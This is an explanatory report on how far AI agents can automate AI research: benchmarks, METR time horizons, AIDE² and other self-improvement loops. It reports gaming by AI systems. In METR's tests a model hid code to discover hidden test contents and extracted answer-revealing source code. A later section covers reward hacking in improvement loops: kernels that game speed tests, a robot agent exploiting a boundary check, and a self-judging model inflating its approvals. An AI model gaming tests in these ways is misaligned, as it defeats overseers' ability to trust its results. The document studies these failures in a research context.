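| Level | What searches have found | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hyperparameters | Settings as good as experts choose, or better | The list of settings and the score |
| 2. Architecture | Networks about as good as the best hand-designed ones of the time | The parts, how they could connect and the score |
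| 3. Learning algorithm | Lion and DiscoPOP, which were new, and AutoML-Zero's rediscoveries | The operations or the part to replace, the test tasks and the score |
| 4. Program code | A new matrix multiplication method, faster kernels and new uses of known training methods | The problem, the starting code and the score |
| 5. Problem and measure | Nothing in these projects | The problem and the score |

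Automated searches have invented algorithms, including at least one that trains a model in commercial use. Since 2016 people have set less and less of the search space in advance, but in all of these projects they still chose the score used to judge the results.

No published algorithm found by automated search has yet changed how developers build AI as much as residual connections or the Transformer, which people invented. Lion improves one step of training, and its benefit for language models is uncertain. AlphaEvolve's measured 1 per cent saving in training a leading model came from better engineering of an existing calculation. Companies may be using discovered learning algorithms that they have not published.

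## How much of an AI researcher's work can AI do now?

In the searches described so far, software worked towards a score that people had chosen. AI researchers also choose the score, and their work can be divided by how much other people have already decided. A researcher told to retrain a photo classifier at half the learning rate and report the error is carrying out a specified experiment. A researcher told to find out why the classifier mislabels receipts is running an open-ended project, because they have been given a goal but must choose the experiments. Somebody also has to decide whether the receipt problem is worth working on.

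By late 2026, agents could carry out many specified experiments better than skilled people. They had also done much better than two human researchers in at least one open-ended project, for which people had supplied a clear score. Tests of whether agents can choose what is worth doing gave weaker, mixed results.

### Carrying out a specified experiment

Two tests from late 2024 give a baseline for what AI agents could do. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* gave them 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model, and the best agent earned at least a bronze medal in about 17 per cent of them. *RE-Bench*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used seven machine learning engineering problems that 61 human experts also tried. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored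 about twice as high when both had 32 hours, because they made better use of the extra time.

Neither test separates the strongest models very well any more. METR added the RE-Bench problems to a larger suite of timed tasks, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described as nearly saturated by March 2026. OpenAI did not include MLE-bench among the self-improvement scores it published with its GPT-5.6 models in July. Another test, CORE-Bench, measures whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later.

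Anthropic tests every model it releases in its Claude family by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

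If the original code took an hour, Opus 4 would have cut that to 20 minutes, the person to 15 minutes and Mythos Preview to about 70 seconds. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. The comparison with people on the same code is more informative, though they had only a working day or less, and a person with a month might get much further. The task is also almost ideal for an agent because the goal never changes, each attempt gets a score straight away, and the checks catch most changes that break the code.

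OpenAI combines several tests into one number, which it calls the RSI Index, for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the tasks as real AI research work, such as debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. It gives these scores for GPT-5.5 and for Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
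|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 57.9% |

The index is not the plain average of the four tests above it, which would be 30.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 47.3 per cent for Sol. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving systems, points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula. So 57.9 per cent is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement. The newer model is better at this collection of tasks, since the index rose by 16.2 points and every published part of it rose too. Terra, a cheaper GPT-5.6 model, scored 14.5 per cent on NanoGPT, well above Sol, so the ranking of models on any one part is less reliable.

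OpenAI also rates its models by the risks they pose. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Agents do less well on the tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An average for "research tasks" therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers hand over.

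### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure puts all such tasks on one scale. It times human experts on each task, then works out the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. That length is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. The usual calculation assumes that

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h/t)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when t equals h, which means a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 0.6. The system would complete about 77 per cent of three-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 48-hour tasks. It would be 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 2.4 hours or less, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean someone can leave the system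 alone for 12 hours and expect a good result. The hours are also how long a person would take, and the agent may take much less.

Anthropic cites METR's estimates of its models' horizons: about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones because METR's suite has few very long tasks, and METR estimated the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was much too low.

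Cheating then made the estimates worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model under the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

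| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Working 11,400 hours would take a full-time employee more than five years. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

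The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from four minutes to an hour and a half between 2024 and 2025 fell within that easier range, so progress that year looks faster than it was.

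The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exact. Plausible errors in those times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and correcting for that could change the doubling time.

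On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says the exponential trend continued on tasks whose results software can check. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest horizons, including that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

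OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, whereas a system with a horizon of a week should finish well over half. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure this gap. He compares the task lengths at which agents reach 80 per cent success inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons, which he infers from the models' scores on a broader index of capability. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the task lengths inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

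Some of that difference may come from the conversion, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. Researchers may also give agents tasks they expect to be awkward. But the conversion alone can hardly explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and an automatic check, whereas a task inside a company often depends on undocumented code and on what a colleague meant. METR's horizons are good evidence that agents are improving quickly, but they are not a reliable guide to how many hours of a researcher's week agents can take over.

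### Running an open-ended project

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an AI safety question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with agents working in parallel, and used the results to decide what to try next.

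The project had a clear score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it closes:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak and strong models in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model, trained on correct answers, gets 80 per cent. A method that recovers 23 per cent of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6 per cent, and one that recovers 97 per cent would bring it to 79.4 per cent.

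The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. That is roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people would have put in during a 40-hour week, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent does better research per hour. But it does show that a laboratory can buy 800 hours of competent research quickly and for less than many researchers earn in two months, which may matter more than how much an agent achieves per hour.

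The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents that try many methods against one score can end up with a method that suits the particular models and data in the test. People had also written the scoring rubric, so the agents did not have to work out what counted as success.

Other evidence comes from how companies use their own agents. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training is the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant, and it involves many choices about data and method. Anthropic classifies sessions in which its staff use Claude to write and run code. In the most open-ended group, Claude's success rate rose from about 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade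 was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken a person two or three days.

A Claude model judged whether those sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time, so the rise is less certain than it looks. OpenAI's figures suggest more dependence on people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic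 does not count a session as successful if Claude needed correcting, whereas OpenAI can count a task as successful even if people intervened, so the two companies' success rates can't be compared directly.

### Choosing what is worth doing

Research judgement is hard to test because a good decision may take months to show results, and nobody sees what would have happened after a different one. METR's November update included two attempts to test it. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments, which can't be checked automatically, and did worse than people.

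Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem to conflict, but most likely the best designs came close to being useful without saving METR any work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

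Anthropic tested a smaller decision, what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on questions such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In 129 of these, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

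Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The same judge scored all the models on the same moments, so the rise is reasonable evidence that they were getting better at this.

The 64 per cent comes from 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the researchers had gone wrong, so it is not evidence that the model had better judgement than they did. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

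The two results together give a rough idea of what would happen over a whole project. Let p be the share of decisions that are detours, treat all the others as strong moves, and take 20 per cent as the figure for Mythos Preview. The model would then win

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all comparisons. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to about 24 per cent. The model would win more than half only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. A researcher who always followed the model would probably do worse than before, but one who asked it for a second opinion when the work was going badly might do better.

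Anthropic's 64 per cent looks better than METR's results partly because the two tests set different standards. A model in Anthropic's test had only to beat a choice that had turned out badly, while a design in METR's had to be good enough for METR's researchers to consider it useful.

Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a different kind of decision from designing a new evaluation. A researcher partway through an investigation has error messages, earlier results and a known goal, so the choice depends partly on reading the evidence carefully, which models do well. A new evaluation has no results yet, so designing a good one requires predicting whether it will work and whether anyone should care about the answer.

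Another possible explanation is how models are trained. Developers have improved models at programming and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. Checking whether a research direction was a good choice is slow, and often there is no agreed answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If this explanation is right, judgement would improve more slowly than experimental skill but would still improve, as METR's results on evaluation design also suggest.

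For now, people do most of this work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output from January to August 2026 by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. The amount of output is a poor measure of planning's importance, since a decision to use a thousand chips for a month may take one sentence.

When trials are cheap, agents can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and keeping the one that scores highest. The $18,000 cost of the weak-supervisor project covered the ideas that failed as well as the one that worked. This approach doesn't work for a new architecture whose advantage appears only in very large training runs, or for a question that nobody yet knows how to score.

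## Has an AI system become better at improving itself?

Agents do best at research that software can score, which can include rewriting an agent's code. Several groups have built agents that rewrite agents, and the new versions often do better at their tasks. Recursive self-improvement also requires the new version to be better at producing the next improvement. A few experiments in narrow settings have found agents that meet this requirement. AIDE², which applied the idea to an agent that does AI research, produced a much better agent but could not show that the new agent was better at making further improvements.

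### How to test an improver

A rising score can't prove that an agent has become better at improving itself. Suppose an agent that tunes photo classifiers rewrites itself ten times, and its score rises by more each time. It may have become better at rewriting itself, or an early rewrite may have fixed a bug that would have hidden the benefit of later ones. Shrinking gains are just as ambiguous, because an agent close to a perfect score has little left to gain, however good it is at improving itself.

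Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a "swap test" that separates these explanations. Researchers give an early improver and a later one the same starting system and the same budget, then test the results on tasks that played no part in the work. The later improver is better if

g(s, later improver) > g(s, early improver)

where g is the expected gain when an improver works on the starting system s. Equal starting scores are not enough. Two systems might both score zero, while any improver at all would add 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other.

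Few researchers run controlled tests of whether an AI system has become better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed that the system had become better at making improvements, but only four compared earlier and later versions from the same starting point with equal budgets.

### How AIDE² works

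Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, published AIDE² in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, an agent receives some working code, a way to score it and a fixed budget in dollars. The budget covers both the language model's fees and the cost of running the code. The agent edits the code, runs it, reads the score and tries again until the money runs out, then hands in one solution. The outer loop applies the same method to the inner agent's own code:

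1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of research tasks, with the same budget as every earlier version.
3. Software scores its solutions on held-out data that the inner agent never sees. The average is the agent's grade.
4. If the grade is the highest so far, the new version becomes the one to rewrite next. Otherwise the old version stays.

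The tasks cover machine learning engineering, puzzles like those in programming contests, and improvements to other agents' harnesses. Fixing the budget prevents an agent from earning a higher grade just by spending more.

### The eight-day run

The run started from a pared-down version of Weco's older agent, AIDE. Over eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals, of which the loop accepted seven. The best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

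Seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they sound. Chen and colleagues consider a loop in which every proposal is exactly as good as the original and only independent noise separates the grades. The second grade has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the loop would accept about

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

of them. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four proposals. If those runs were equally long, the three runs accepted 13 in total, and noise alone would produce about 12.6. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some proposals scored far below the version they would have replaced, and a bad proposal rarely wins by luck. Still, tests on other tasks are much better evidence than the number of acceptances.

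The code did change substantially. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five approaches, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It chooses between them using a formula from 2002 that favours approaches that have done well or had few tries. Every five steps, it continues its best solution with a different approach. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to about 50 times smaller by the end of a run and left more money for trials.

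These changes go well beyond tuning hyperparameters, but they mostly combine methods that programmers already knew. The same is true of many rejected proposals, including voting, restarts and tournaments. One accepted addition, a rule to avoid picking solutions with lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent picked.

### Results on outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that the run had not used. Higher scores are better, and each benchmark has its own scale.

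| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version from step 47 | Final version, from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

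The final version beat the starting agent on all four, so the loop had found real improvements. The weather result is striking because the run included nothing like a physics-based forecasting model, but it comes from one task with three attempts per agent. Most of the gains came by step 47, and only ALE-Bench improved much after that.

The comparison with the human-built agent is closer. The final version's lead on FML-Bench is much smaller than the margin of error, and its lead on MLE-bench is about equal to the standard error of that lead. The final version won easily on ALE-Bench, but there the human-built agent did no better than the pared-down agent the run started with.

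The new harness also helped language models that the run had not used. With a budget of $20 per attempt, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench in the final harness. Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting harness. On MLE-bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance. A better harness may therefore help a stronger model less on some kinds of work.

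### Did AIDE² become a better improver?

Weco's human-built agent, not the agent it was improving, wrote all 99 proposed rewrites during the eight-day run. Each accepted version was only the code that the human-built agent edited next, although Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes each one as taking over the next round of research.

People also set the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite. The language models stayed the same throughout: Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer agent, and Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner ones. So the run showed that an improver built by people could produce better research agents.

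Srikanth and colleagues then ran a test they call the "ignition test". They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and had it rewrite a copy of itself. For comparison, they had the human-built agent rewrite the same starting copy. Each outer agent completed three runs of 50 steps.

The discovered agent kept producing improvements that the loop accepted. Its runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-built agent took about 40. Individual runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and do not claim that either agent is better at making improvements.

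The main run allows another comparison, because the human-built agent also spent its last 52 steps rewriting the version from step 47 or its successors. It finished at 0.778. The two outer agents may be equally good, or Gemini 3 Flash may be unable to score much above 0.78 on these tasks in any harness. In the second case, a much better improver would finish with about the same score but reach it sooner, as the discovered agent seemed to. More runs could show how quickly each agent reaches that score, but it would take harder tasks to show whether one could go further.

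The ignition test also doesn't compare the discovered agent with the pared-down agent that the run started from, only with the engineers' best agent. If the starting agent took the outer role and finished at 0.75, that would be evidence that the rewrites had made the agent better at improving agents, even though the discovered agent had only caught up with the engineers' version. Srikanth and colleagues report no such run. They say a definitive test would cost too much because it needs many more runs and a full set of outside benchmarks for each resulting agent.

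### From proof to trial and error

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has a stricter rule than any of these systems. This program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. If its assumptions were right, no rewrite would be a mistake. Such proofs are hard to find. Even for a photo classifier, nobody can prove that a new update rule will make fewer errors on photographs that haven't been taken yet. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible implementation remained out of reach until powerful language model agents arrived, and later systems replaced proof with testing.

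Zelikman and colleagues presented STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2024. It starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver was better than the original at improving programs for held-out tasks. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, rewriting didn't help. Chen and colleagues checked 20 established works on self-improvement, and STOP was the only one with a full swap test. It is a real but small example of an improver getting better at improving, and it could not change the language model on which its success depended.

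The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some of them to rewrite their own code and tests the results. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The method relies on the plausible assumption that an agent that writes better code is also better at rewriting itself, but later work on similar agents found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. The machine also could not change how it kept the archive or chose which agents to rewrite. A successor, Hyperagents, made the procedure for rewriting agents editable too.

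*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) provides a clearer positive result. Chen and colleagues took two copies of one system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated improver, using equal budgets and keeping the test data sealed. They report that the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

That test covers one update to one improver. Gains would compound only if the advantage kept growing, so the next improver would have to beat 7.2 points by more than 2.3 in the same test. Wu and colleagues' survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly finds that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but that none has shown reliable acceleration.

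### A model that edits its own weights

AIDE², STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine change the code around a language model but not its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues let a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 edit its own weights. They gave the model its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of trial runs. They blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to work out each edit by reasoning and writing code.

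One tool lets the model weaken a particular signal inside the network:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

Here W is a matrix of weights, u is a direction in the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and α is the fraction of the matrix's output along u that the edit removes. If the matrix would add 5 units along u and α is 0.2, it adds 4 after the edit.

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems that the model had not seen. Before the edit, many answers ran out of space, including one in which the model repeated the same sentence 549 times. Fewer answers ran out of space afterwards, so at least part of the gain came from finishing more answers, not from better mathematics.

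Fan and colleagues report that accuracy rose and never fell over eight sessions, but the model withdrew its edit in five of them. Every session began with the original weights, so the sessions were repeated attempts by the same improver rather than successive generations of improvers. A swap test would compare the original and edited models as improvers by having each edit a fresh copy of the original weights, with the same number of trials.

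Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4-billion version withdrew edits that had stopped it solving any problems. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. As with STOP, success depended on starting with a capable enough model.

### Reward hacking inside improvement loops

A loop that accepts whatever scores highest can select agents that are good at exploiting the score. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with kernels, which the AIDE² run had not included as a task. Each agent tried to make kernels run faster in an isolated test, and the researchers then put those kernels into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 per cent faster in isolation but either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

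The starting agent did this in 55 per cent of 38 cases (about 21), the human-built agent in 39 per cent (about 15) and the final agent in 32 per cent (about 12). The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the difference of three cases between the final and human-built agents could easily be chance. The measure also doesn't distinguish deliberate exploits from kernels that happen to work badly elsewhere.

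The held-out grade is one likely reason for the fall. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had improved the score visible to the inner agent but not the held-out score. A loop that used only the visible score would have accepted them. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will determine the result. In another case, the agent found that a scoring script crashed on every test whenever one test failed, and it repaired the script instead of exploiting it.

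Other self-improvement loops have gone wrong despite elaborate checks. Chen and colleagues describe a robot-control system that accepted a change only if it had passed repeated trials and a held-out task. The system never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. Its test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

In another experiment, a model judged its own answers. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same mistakes, so using a different judge is not always enough. If the loop's own judge overstates an improvement by 20 points, an outside judge that shares half of that bias will still overstate it by 10.

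Sometimes the agent has merely become too specialised. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-rewriting coding agent, raised its accuracy on the 60 tasks used in its loop from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. These gains are still useful, but the loop's own score greatly overstates how much the agent improved on other tasks.

### How close is this to recursive self-improvement?

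In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published a five-level roadmap called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The levels describe how much of the improvement process an AI system controls, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) explains:

| Roadmap level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
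| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

The researchers placed 75.4 per cent of 491 papers at levels 1 and 2, and only 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at level 5. At level 5, people may still set the goals, protect the tests and veto releases.

By these descriptions, AIDE²'s main run fits level 2. The outer agent found weaknesses in the inner agent and chose how to fix them, but it did not change the outer loop, which people had built. The ignition test comes closer to level 5, because the loop had produced the agent in charge. STOP and Hyperagents also arguably fit level 5, since they can rewrite their improvers. The Gödel machine would fit level 5 if anyone could build a working one. The weight-editing model fits level 2, because it diagnoses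 and repairs its own failures within a procedure that people designed.

The levels concern control, so a high level doesn't mean that a system improves itself well. STOP could rewrite its improver with every language model it used, but the rewrites helped only with GPT-4.

Some writers would place these results higher. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AIDE² as documented recursive self-improvement, though it leaves open whether the gains can compound indefinitely. Huxiu uses a different scale, where level 3 means a model improves its own weights or training and level 4 is full recursive self-improvement. It puts AIDE² at level 2 and calls the weight-editing result experimental evidence for level 3.

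Anthropic would place these systems lower, because it uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It says "We are not there yet". AIDE² rewrote a harness, which is a much smaller job than developing a new language model.

Before AIDE² appeared, Der Spiegel (2026) reported a similar view from an interviewee named Yang, who argued that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at evaluating its own results. The first point applies only partly to AIDE², because its outer agent chose which parts of the harness to rewrite, although people had decided that it should work on the harness. The second still applies, because people supplied the tasks and the held-out tests used to decide which rewrites to keep.

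## How much faster does AI development go with this help?

Agents can make a laboratory faster just by writing code and running experiments for people who still choose the questions, even if the agents don't become better at improving themselves. The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, which concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the published report. Most other figures measure how much people produce, which can rise far more than the pace of progress.

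### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose a researcher working on the photo classifier used to run one experiment a week and now, with an agent's help, runs four. The researcher's output has quadrupled. Research productivity, meaning useful findings per researcher, will rise less if the three extra experiments are ones nobody had thought worth running. The pace of progress, here the speed at which the classifier's errors fall, may rise even less, because it also depends on new photographs and computing power, which the agent doesn't supply, and because later improvements are usually harder to find than earlier ones.

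A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives the gain when AI speeds up only part of a job. Let p be the share of the time that this part took before AI, and s how many times faster it now goes. A job that used to take one day takes (1 − p) + p/s days, so the overall speed-up is

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

A ten-day project might take eight days of coding and two days of deciding what to do and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times faster, the project takes three days, which is 3.3 times faster. Even if coding takes no time, the project still takes two days.

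| Share of the work that AI speeds up | How much faster that share goes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 80% | Infinitely | 5 times |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same order. But they may start a second project while they wait for the first, or switch to projects that need a lot of code because code has become easier to produce. Either change could raise their output above what the formula predicts.

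### Anthropic's code and staff polls

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level.

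The formula uses the share of working time that coding used to take and how much faster people now finish the same coding work. The 80 per cent figure is the share of code that Claude writes now, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code may be doing different work, so neither 80 per cent nor 8 belongs in the formula.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they shouldn't be counted as four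 years saved, because Anthropic had not been planning to spend that much of an engineer's time on them.

The code figure may still set a rough minimum for the gain in researchers' output. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). For example, if 1 per cent more code raises a researcher's output by a third of 1 per cent, eight times the code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. But Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025. If half the new lines were padding, the same calculation would give a gain of only 1.6 times. Kwa presented this as a personal opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

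Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

By the formula, a fourfold gain across all of a person's work would require AI to remove 75 per cent of the work completely, or make 86 per cent of it eight times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes testing such a claim by asking whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

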